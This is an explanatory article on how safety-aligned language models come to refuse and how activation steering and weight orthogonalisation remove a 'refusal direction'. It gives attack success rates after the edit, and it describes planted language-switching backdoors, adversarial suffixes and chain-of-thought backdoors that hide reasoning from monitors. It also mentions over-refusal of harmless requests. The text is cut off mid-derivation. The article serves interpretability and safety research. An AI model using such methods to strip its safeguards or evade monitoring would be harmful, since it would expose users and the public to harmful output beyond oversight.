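# Overriding refusal and neutralising backdoors by model steering: what the experiments show about safety-aligned models

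## What are refusal training, steering and backdoors?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Developers train the models behind chat assistants in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of pieces of web pages and other documents. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't consistently answer questions or refuse them. Developers teach it both behaviours through further training, called fine-tuning. A safety-aligned model is one that, after fine-tuning, can follow instructions and tends to decline harmful requests.

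Steering changes a trained model's behaviour by altering its internal computation. Researchers have used it to switch off refusal, and have also tried it on backdoors, which are behaviours learned in training that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

### How a model comes to refuse

The simplest way to teach refusal is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with the answers they want, and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that fix how it computes) until those answers become likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-cautious models, writes the quantity that training minimises as

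$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th piece of the desired answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that piece after everything before it. The formula has no term for harm, so the model learns refusal only from the data $\mathcal{D}$, which mixes ordinary questions and answers with toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. The paper cites earlier work in which a model answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely after training on data where refusals made up about 5% of the pairs.

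Other developers use preference training, in which people compare candidate answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the best-known version of this method, describes it as central to how early chat models learned to separate safe from unsafe requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models of eight to nine billion weights to refuse in three ways: by plain imitation, by imitation of written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and by preference. The training method changed how the models computed refusal, beyond the effect of the data. No method achieved all three of the researchers' goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, safety without a loss of ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. The first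 and last goals probably conflict, because if a small edit can correct a behaviour, a small edit may also be able to remove it.

Fine-tuning leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining intact. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the argument that safety fine-tuning often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. If that is right, a safety-aligned model still has whatever it would need to answer a harmful request. The survey contrasts this with filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never acquires the ability. Disabling refusal in such a model would then expose much less harmful ability.

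Refusal training can also make models decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The textbook describes early chat models that misread a question about Linux processes (running programs), declined it, and suggested learning how to manage processes effectively instead.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one splits into several. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Gaperon-8B, one of three French-English models that Godey, Antoun and colleagues presented in *Gaperon* (2025), has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

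Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its second part, a small network called an MLP, transforms what has arrived at each position. Neither overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave researchers the picture they now use for this: a running vector for each token, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

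$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(a_k + m_k\big)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that the model looked up for the token, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of layer $k$'s attention and MLP. The numbers that arise in this way while the model processes a given input are its activations. They differ from prompt to prompt, whereas the weights stay the same.

Researchers rarely find a concept in just one of those 4,096 numbers, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. They look for directions, which are particular mixtures of all the numbers. If $u$ is a direction of length one, the dot product $u \cdot h$ measures how much of it the stream contains at that point. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a direction that changes a behaviour does not establish that it is the only internal representation of that behaviour, or a complete one.

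### Steering a running model and editing its weights

A person who wants a different answer from a finished model can change the prompt or train the model further. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) sets steering beside these two as a third option, one that acts on the activations themselves and so leaves the weights alone and can be undone at once. In its commonest form the researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream as the model works:

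$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. The vector usually comes from a contrast. According to the short history in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Turner and colleagues in 2023 took the difference in activations between opposing prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues in 2024 averaged such differences over many examples to get a steadier direction. This is the difference-in-means: the mean activation on one set of prompts minus the mean on a contrasting set. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined medical assistant that abandons sound advice as soon as the patient objects. The researcher collects pairs of texts, one holding to an assessment and one giving way, averages the difference between their activations, and adds the result to the stream while the assistant writes its replies.

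Steering can also remove part of the stream. Directional ablation subtracts $(u \cdot h)\,u$, the part that lies along $u$, and leaves the rest unchanged.

The second form of steering changes the weights, so it lasts. It can have exactly the same effect as the first. If the researcher edits every part of the model that writes to the stream so that none of them can write along $u$, the sum above never gains a component along $u$, and there is nothing to subtract. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) prove this equivalence in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and call the edit weight orthogonalisation. A result measured with one method therefore holds for the other. The equivalence is specific to this operation, and an intervention that switches on only for certain inputs has no such simple counterpart in the weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) links steering to weight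 editing more loosely, using a steering vector to guide which individual components to edit and by how much. In its tests on making models safer, this beat the strongest ordinary steering method by 17.2% at equal performance on other tasks.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reserves the word "steering" for interventions on a running model, while *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) treats activation editing and parameter editing as two families with the same purpose. The wider sense suits the study of refusal better, given the equivalence of the two forms. The main practical difference is that someone must apply a running intervention each time, whereas a parameter edit is saved in the model file. A running intervention's effect ends when the person stops applying it, so a researcher can easily try many strengths. Anyone who downloads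 an edited model gets the changed behaviour without doing anything further, and may not know that the model was edited.

Both forms require access to the model's internals, because the researcher must read activations to find a direction and then alter either the activations or the weights. Companies that offer a model only through a website or programming interface typically allow neither. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of safety decisions in models that use tools, analysed the internals of open-weight models but could measure only the outward behaviour of three closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The published evidence on steering refusal therefore comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Arditi and colleagues used 13 of them, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Outsiders cannot test whether the closed flagship models would respond in the same way.

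Open-weight models are also where the question matters most in practice. A company can place filters around a model it hosts, but once it releases the weights, users can remove those filters, as Barez and colleagues point out. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model.

### A backdoor that switches the language to French

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. Gaperon's makers planted a backdoor in it as a harmless test case for other researchers. They added 25,600 English passages to the pretraining data, each of which switched to French after the same sequence of three Latin words. Each passage appeared only once, among trillions of tokens of ordinary text. When Godey and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,000 new English documents, the Latin words switched the output to French in 91.2% of cases for the smallest model, 98.9% for the middle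 one and 99.3% for the largest. A second trigger did the same for German. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a similar switch from English to German in another family of models.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that the trigger needs three specific words, which make up nine tokens in Gaperon-8B, but works with them in almost any order. Only complete reversal lowered the success rate much, to about 70%. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries broke the effect almost entirely. Someone who tested the model without knowing the words would see an ordinary bilingual system.

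Malicious backdoors follow the same pattern but trigger harmful output, such as unsafe code. Kulumba and colleagues studied the French backdoor instead because training a model to do something harmful on cue can also spoil its behaviour at other times, and because a change of language is far easier to measure than harm. It is not yet known whether harmful backdoors work the same way internally.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A backdoor can work through this reasoning. In the French example, the trigger could first make the model write that the reader has asked for French, and the model would then answer from that false premise. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks of this kind. Some make the model skip its reasoning, which leaves a monitor nothing to inspect. Others corrupt the intermediate steps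 while the reasoning still looks coherent, or supply flawed worked examples from which the model generalises. The survey also includes attacks that sit entirely in the prompt, which are not backdoors in the strict sense. These leave the weights unchanged, so editing the weights could not remove them. A true chain-of-thought backdoor is trained into the model, as in the "sleeper agents" of 2024, models whose planted behaviour survived standard safety training.

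### One method for a safeguard and a defect

Refusal and the switch to French are both behaviours that only some inputs trigger, and researchers study both by looking for an internal state that causes the behaviour and then removing that state. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) use activation patching to study Gaperon's triggers, and they list refusal among the behaviours that such tools had already helped to explain.

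Patching works by transplant. Kulumba and colleagues run the model once on a text with the trigger and store its activations. They run it again with the trigger spoiled, so that the output stays English. Then they repeat the spoiled run with a single stored activation put back in place, and see how far the output moves towards French:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{spoiled}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{spoiled}}} \times 100\%$$

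where $D$ is the average score that the model gives to a set of typical French tokens minus the average for English ones. The reverse transplant, a spoiled activation in a triggered run, tests whether the state is necessary. It was. Replacing the stream at the last token of the input, at any layer, removed about 95% of the effect when the researchers had spoiled the trigger with ordinary English words.

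Finding such a state is easier for refusal than for a backdoor that someone else planted. Arditi and colleagues found what they call the refusal direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, which anyone can collect. The same comparison for a backdoor requires inputs with and without the trigger, and a defender may not know the trigger. All of Kulumba and colleagues' findings about the French switch depended on knowing its three trigger words. Through much of the network, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English in the residual stream labelled the triggered text as English, even though the signal that would switch it to French was already present.

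Experiments on refusal and backdoors usually measure the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that produce the unwanted behaviour under study, but a change in this rate has opposite meanings in the two cases. For refusal, the unwanted behaviour is compliance with a harmful request, so a higher rate after steering means that the model's safeguard is weaker. For a backdoor, it is the triggered behaviour, so steering that lowers the rate has made the model safer.

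A low rate proves little by itself. A model that refused everything would never comply with a harmful request, so studies that strengthen refusal also need to count over-refusals. Similarly, a model that produced gibberish would not answer in French. The third measure is therefore general utility, meaning performance on tasks unrelated to the behaviour being steered, usually scored on standard test sets called benchmarks. Losing general utility is a real concern with the French trigger. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten attention components most responsible for the trigger's effect and the ten most responsible for ordinary output in the target language. The two lists shared between three and six components, depending on the model and the language. They warn that removing the shared components could damage the model's general abilities. Kulumba and colleagues saw something similar when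 they spoiled the last trigger position, which stopped the switch to French but sometimes turned the output into nonsense. They did not measure how often this happened.

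## Does one direction inside the model control refusal?

The claim that a single direction controls refusal dates from 27 April 2024, when Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published a preview of their findings, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They presented the full paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. In each model they examined, removing the direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. "Mediated" in the title means that a harmful request increases the amount of this direction in the model's residual stream, and that increase makes the model refuse.

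The 13 open chat models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3). The developers of Qwen and Yi had aligned their models by fine-tuning on examples, while those of Gemma and the Llamas had used preference training. Both groups had a refusal direction. This result was not guaranteed, since Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found that the training method affects how a model computes refusal.

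### Finding the direction

The researchers drew 128 harmful instructions from published test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. They ran each model on both sets and recorded the residual stream as the model was about to answer. If $x(t)$ is the recorded vector for prompt $t$, the calculation is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} x(t), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} x(t), \qquad r = \mu - \nu$$

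The vector $r$ is called the difference-in-means. Averaging cancels much of what distinguishes the prompts within each set, and subtracting one average from the other leaves what separates the sets. The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages. When only its direction matters, the researchers scale $r$ to length one, giving $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$.

The difference between harmful and harmless activations can be measured at many points in a network. For each model, Arditi and colleagues chose one of these differences for its effect on refusal in a separate set of prompts. They then tested it on prompts that were neither in that set nor in the one used to compute the differences. The tests therefore show that at least one difference works, but not that all of them do. The researchers describe the paper as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to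 find the direction.

### Adding the direction and removing it

Activation addition puts the whole difference into the stream at one layer, for every token:

$$x' = x + r$$

Since $\nu + r = \mu$, this moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one.

Directional ablation takes out whatever part of the stream lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x)$$

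The researchers applied it at every layer and every token, so that no part of the model could ever read anything along $\hat r$.

Two numbers are enough to see how ablation works, although real models use thousands. Take $\hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, which has length one because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and let the stream be $x = (2,\ 1)$. The dot product is

$$\hat r\cdot x = 0.6\times 2 + 0.8\times 1 = 2$$

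so the part of $x$ along the direction is $2\times(0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.2,\ 1.6)$. Subtracting it gives

$$x' = (2,\ 1) - (1.2,\ 1.6) = (0.8,\ -0.6)$$

The new vector has no component along $\hat r$, because $0.6\times 0.8 + 0.8\times(-0.6) = 0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. Both numbers in the vector have changed, but the part of $x$ at right angles to $\hat r$ is the same as before.

Addition raises the amount along the direction by the same quantity on every prompt, whereas ablation sets it to zero. If $r$ had length one in this example, adding it would give $(2.6,\ 1.8)$ and raise the dot product with $\hat r$ from 2 to 3. The zero that ablation produces may not be the normal level for harmless prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation, so zeroing one can put a model in a state that it never reaches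 by itself. Still, ablating the refusal direction seems to have done little damage, since the edited models lost less than 1% on average on standard tests of ability, apart from one on truthfulness.

### Why editing the weights has the same effect

A part of the model that writes to the stream does so through a matrix $W$, a grid of weights that turns the part's internal numbers $z$ into the vector $Wz$ and adds it to what is already there:

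$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{pre}} + Wz$$

Ablating the result, and writing the dot product $\hat r\cdot x$ in matrix notation as $\hat r^{\mathsf T}x$, gives

$$x'_{\text{post}} = \big(x_{\text{pre}} - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}x_{\text{pre}}\big) + \big(W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}W\big)z$$

If ablation has already cleaned everything that earlier parts wrote, then $\hat r^{\mathsf T}x_{\text{pre}} = 0$ and the first bracket is simply $x_{\text{pre}}$. What remains is

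$$x'_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{pre}} + W'z, \qquad W' = W - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\mathsf T}W)$$

An unmodified run with the weights $W'$ produces exactly the same vector. The condition on $x_{\text{pre}}$ holds at the start because the model's table of token vectors gets the same edit, and each later part then passes on a stream that still meets the condition.

The formula for $W'$ does to each column of the matrix what ablation does to an activation. For any $z$, $W'z is a weighted sum of the columns of $W'$, and since none of these columns has a component along $\hat r$, the sum has none either. For example, suppose the stream holds $(-4,\ 3)$, which has no component along $\hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, and a part of the model whose matrix has the single column $(2,\ 1)$ writes to it with $z = 1$. The stream becomes $(-2,\ 4)$, whose dot product with $\hat r$ is 2, and ablation turns it into $(-3.2,\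 2.4)$. With the edited column $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, calculated above, the stream becomes $(-4,\ 3) + (0.8,\ -0.6) = (-3.2,\ 2.4)$ without ablation.

The two methods are equivalent only if the edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream. The later study *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses them interchangeably.

Earlier methods of removing refusal from open models relied on fine-tuning with examples of harmful answers. Weight orthogonalisation needs no such examples and no training, because it only removes the refusal direction from the model's weights. Any harmful content the edited model produces must therefore come from abilities it already had, which fits the "wrapper" view of safety training.

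### What the two tests showed

To test ablation, the researchers used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories, including malware, fraud and invasion of privacy. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. They needed both measures because an answer can avoid every stock phrase and still be harmless, or open with an apology and then comply.

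Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the requests. With the direction ablated, refusals fell and unsafe answers rose. To test activation addition, the researchers used 100 further harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models would normally answer these, but now refused them. A rate measured over 100 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$, which is at most five percentage points, so chance does not plausibly explain shifts from one extreme towards the other.

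Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary for refusal, because ablating it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and sufficient, because adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Neither half of the claim follows from the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain with simple logical circuits. Suppose a model refuses whenever at least one of two internal signals is present. Adding one of them to a harmless prompt would cause a refusal, so it is sufficient. But removing it from a harmful prompt would change nothing while the other signal remained, so it isn't necessary. If the model needed both signals to refuse, removing either one would stop refusal, but adding only one would not cause it.

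*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised model in which several components carry the same signal. If three carriers each contribute 1.5 on harmful prompts and nothing on harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 1, then transplanting any one of them into a harmless run causes a refusal. Removing any one from a harmful run leaves 3.0, so the model still refuses. The effect of a transplant depends on how much the carrier's contribution differs between harmful and harmless prompts, while the effect of removal depends on what the carrier contributes to that run, and neither quantity limits the other. A study that had only added the refusal direction could have been looking at one of many interchangeable carriers, but the ablation result is evidence against that.

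When ablating the direction removes only some refusals, the result is weaker evidence against the claim that one direction controls refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the ablation experiment as a baseline, and the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. The model refused no harmless requests before or after. The effect is large and specific, but about three in ten of the original refusals remained. The direction is therefore not strictly necessary for refusal, because the model still refused in those cases without it.

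One possible reason is that other components compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which normally contribute little to a task but take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. In one study they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Directional ablation is less vulnerable to this than removing a single component, because it also erases anything a backup writes along $\hat r$, but it would not erase what a backup writes along another direction.

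Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their main example of what such experiments can establish. They distinguish three levels of evidence. If a researcher can predict from the activations whether the model will refuse, that is a correlation, and the model may not use the information the researcher reads. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence from intervention, and it holds for the conditions tested. The third and most demanding level concerns individual cases, such as a claim that the model would have complied with a prompt it refused if the direction had been absent. Joshi and colleagues place claims of necessity at this level. They argue that such claims require a model of what stays fixed when one part of the network changes, which an average over many prompts can't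 supply.

The refusal direction is well supported as a control handle, something a researcher can turn to change behaviour. The evidence is weaker for calling it *the* mechanism of refusal, which implies that there is no other. Joshi and colleagues list the refusal paper among works that illustrate how claims in this field can go beyond their evidence. It would be unfair to accuse the paper of passing off correlation as causation, since both of its main tests are interventions, but the complaint about uniqueness is better founded. "A single direction" can mean that one direction is enough, which the experiments support, or that only one exists, which they did not set out to test. Later work found more. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of effective directions with up to five dimensions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026)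 finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

### How reliably the edit disables refusal

Results were less uniform on a second set of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test for comparing jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a safety-aligned model to comply with requests it should decline. They used HarmBench's own classifier to decide whether each answer counted as a success for the attacker. HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's request. Anyone who holds the weights can leave that instruction out, so the researchers also reported results without it.

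| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. The edited model gave a harmful answer to about 126 of the 159 requests with the prompt and about 119 without it. The prompt made a large difference for Llama-2 7B, where the edited model gave a harmful answer to roughly 36 requests with it and 127 without it. In the largest Llama-2, which had the same kind of edit, the system prompt kept the attack success rate below 5%.

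The wording of the default system prompts can't fully explain the difference between Llama-2 and Qwen. Llama-2's prompt explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's is one sentence about being helpful. But when the researchers gave Llama-2's prompt to two edited Qwen models, the success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% in one and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the other. They then tried 12 different system prompts on the edited 7B model of each family. Llama-2's success rate varied widely between prompts, averaging 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen's averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

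The researchers suggest that Llama-2 models are more responsive to system-level instructions, especially about safety, but they don't investigate further. If they are right, the edited Llama-2 has lost its trained tendency to refuse but can still follow an instruction to be careful, and so can answer safely without the missing direction. That would be a second way in which the direction is not strictly necessary. The attack success rate can't confirm this, because evasive or useless answers lower it just as outright refusals do.

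The gap between the two right-hand columns also combines two changes, the edit and the removal of the system prompt. The researchers gave no HarmBench score for unedited models without the system prompt, so some of the 79.9% for Llama-2 7B may come from the missing prompt rather than the edit. The Qwen results don't have this problem because the score rose from 7.0% to 79.2% under the same system prompt.

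Whether the edit disables refusal "reliably" depends on whether the attacker controls the system prompt. Someone who controls the weights does, and can choose whichever setting works better for each model. With that choice, the edit produced harmful answers to between 61% and 84% of requests in all six models. That is a serious failure of the safeguard, though well short of disabling refusal in every case. The Llama-2 figures also show that a result from one setting may not carry over to another. With the system prompt in place, a rival attack that searches for a separate string of text for each request succeeded more often than the edit on all three Llama-2 models, reaching 34.5% on the 7B version, and about as often as the edit on Qwen 7B, at 79.5%. But the attacker has to repeat that search for every request, whereas the edit only has to be made once.

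Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to models they didn't test, especially larger, proprietary or future ones. They tested only open chat models available by the spring of 2024.

### Does the model itself use the direction?

An intervention can change a model's behaviour through a mechanism the model never normally uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, notes that both ablation and steering can produce activations unlike any that arise naturally. Adding a direction may therefore produce a behaviour while bypassing the computation that normally leads to it.

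*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed how this can mislead researchers who transplant activations along a chosen direction. The error requires a "disconnected" direction, along which the two kinds of prompt differ but which has no effect on the output, and a "dormant" direction, which would affect the output but never varies in practice. Suppose that the stream is $(0,\ 0)$ for a harmless prompt and $(2,\ 0)$ for a harmful one, and that later layers ignore the first number but would make the model refuse if the second rose. Transplanting the difference between the prompts along only the diagonal direction $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ moves the harmless activation by $(1,\ 1)$. The second number rises and the model refuses, so the diagonal seems to control the decision, although in ordinary runs the decision depends on neither the diagonal nor the first number.

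The difference-in-means is less exposed to this trap than a direction found by optimising for an effect. By definition, the two averages don't differ along a dormant direction, so that direction contributes only sampling noise to their difference. In the example, the difference-in-means would be $(2,\ 0)$, and adding it would do nothing because it changes only the number that later layers don't use. Some risk remains because the researchers chose each model's vector from many candidates according to its effect.

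The residual stream is arguably a safer place to intervene, because everything passing between layers goes through it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* validated one direction there as faithful to the model's computation and judged such interventions less prone to the illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that this direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, which is odd because the direction is only part of that activation. This doesn't refute the validation, because the size of an effect doesn't settle whether the direction carries the variable in question. The same paper cites a pretrained model in which the moral framing of a text was easy to read from the activations but had no measurable effect on the model's moral verdicts.

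The best evidence that models use the refusal direction in ordinary operation comes from an experiment that changed only the prompt. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Arditi and colleagues found one that worked on Qwen 1.8B, then ran the model on 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. They measured how closely the residual stream aligned with the refusal direction using cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both lengths, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles). The similarity was high for the instructions alone and with the random string, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions.

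They then looked at the eight attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention part) that contributed most to the direction. When a harmful request had no suffix, these heads drew their information from the request. Adding the suffix made them draw it from the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. The attack therefore suppressed the direction, even though whoever devised it didn't know about the direction. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one suffix on the smallest of the 13 models. The suffix may also change other things in the stream that matter as much.

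### What the direction represents

The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does when someone adds or removes it. Arditi and colleagues state that its meaning is unclear, and it might stand for harm, danger, or something people have no word for. The method can't distinguish these possibilities because the harmful instructions differed from the harmless ones in several ways at once. They were about dangerous subjects, the models refused them, and they came from different collections. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that a label describes a direction only in combination with the contrast that produced it. If two properties always occur together in the data, both labels fit the vector equally well.

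To separate harmfulness from refusal, a researcher needs cases in which a model refuses something harmless or answers something harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) used such cases and found the two properties at different places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the formatting tokens that follow, which mark the start of the model's turn, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Without those formatting tokens, the refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B. Steering along the harmfulness direction could also cause refusals, which explains why the two are easy to confuse. But in a task the researchers designed to distinguish them, steering along harmfulness and steering along refusal had opposite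 effects.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the angle between the refusal and harmfulness directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The angle was about 81 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.16), so the directions are almost perpendicular. The harmfulness direction still separated harmful from harmless requests very cleanly.

Since Arditi and colleagues took their averages from the tokens after the instruction, their vector probably reflects the model's decision to refuse more than its recognition of harm. Their suffix experiment supports this reading. Adversarial suffixes sharply reduced activity along the refusal direction, whereas earlier work, which they cite as a contrast, had found that such suffixes leave a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. If this reading is correct, a model with the direction removed may still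 recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway.

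## Is there more to refusal than one direction?

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from a single contrast between dangerous and ordinary requests. Chat models also decline tasks beyond their abilities, questions that leave out necessary information, and questions that treat them as people. Directions computed from these other refusals overlap with the one from dangerous requests but don't match it, which suggests that no single direction represents refusal in general.

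### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate difference-in-means for each of 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, two incomplete or unanswerable questions, and the last consists of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each category, the researchers ran 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones through versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with seven to nine billion weights.

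In Gemma, the directions for two different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because fresh samples from the same category gave directions with an average similarity above 0.95. Still, 0.5 is a substantial overlap, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for the categories about limits and missing information.

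The researchers then added each direction to the stream while the model answered 200 test prompts, half of which called for refusal and half of which were harmless. They had chosen the prompts so that the unsteered model got exactly half of each group right. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on the prompts that called for refusal and 93–100% on the harmless ones, so accuracy stayed at about 50%. Most directions did the same in Llama and Qwen. The main exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which barely changed Qwen's behaviour.

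These figures alone are weak evidence that the directions are equivalent, because a model that refuses everything scores 100% on both measures, whatever made it do so. The results at lower strengths are more informative. Refusals and over-refusals also rose together at those strengths, although the directions from outside the safety categories took effect more gradually.

The wording of the refusals did differ between directions. When asked how to steal money from an old woman, Gemma replied under one direction that it was an AI that could not act in the real world, and under another that it did not understand the question. When a language model sorted 25 steered responses per direction, the pattern was clearest in Gemma, where the two directions about the model's limits produced refusals citing inability every time. In Llama, one of those two directions produced refusals about safety more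 often than any other kind.

Removing the directions had much less uniform effects. The researchers measured the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing after the edit. In Gemma, this share was at most 14.1% for any single category's direction. In Qwen, it ranged from 0.9% to 73.5%, depending on the category. But removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories raised the share to 87.1% in Qwen, 81.1% in Gemma and 69.5% in Llama. This supports the view that a single direction can control refusal, but it also shows that a direction computed from one category can miss much of what keeps a model refusing.

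The ablation results in the paper's text and table seem inconsistent. According to the text, removing the general safety direction made refusals of safety-style prompts collapse, while the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories about limits and missing information. In the table, removing the same direction changed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma and 14.1% in Llama. These results would be consistent if other kinds of refusal made up most of the test pool. The differences between single categories are therefore less certain than the result for the mixture, which held in all three models.

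### How different directions can act alike

To see what the directions have in common, the researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that decomposes an activation into many features, few of them active at once. Leaving aside a constant term, it approximates the stream as

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction that belongs to feature $j$ and $z_j$ is how active that feature is, which for most features is zero. For each category, the researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered.

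A few features ranked highly in all 11 categories, while a larger number did so in only one or a few. The shared features included ones for harmful requests and prohibited content. The others were associated with particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers or short statements of confusion. These labels are approximate, because a language model helped to assign them and several features were labelled differently in different datasets. The evidence from steering is firmer. Steering with the average of a category's ten top-ranked features again raised refusals and over-refusals together, while randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects.

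A simplified calculation shows how a shared core can make the directions similar when added and different when removed. Let $c$ be the shared part of refusal and $s_i$ the part specific to category $i$, all of length one and at right angles to each other, and let each category's direction be an equal mixture:

$$r_i = \frac{c + s_i}{\sqrt 2}$$

Any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the typical range for Gemma. Adding any $r_i$ adds the same amount of $c$, so every category's direction pushes the model equally towards refusal. Adding $r_i$ also adds some $s_i$, which could explain the differences in wording.

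Now suppose the stream contains an amount $m$ of the shared part, and a researcher ablates $r_i$:

$$x' = mc - r_i\,(r_i\cdot mc) = \tfrac{m}{2}\,c - \tfrac{m}{2}\,s_i$$

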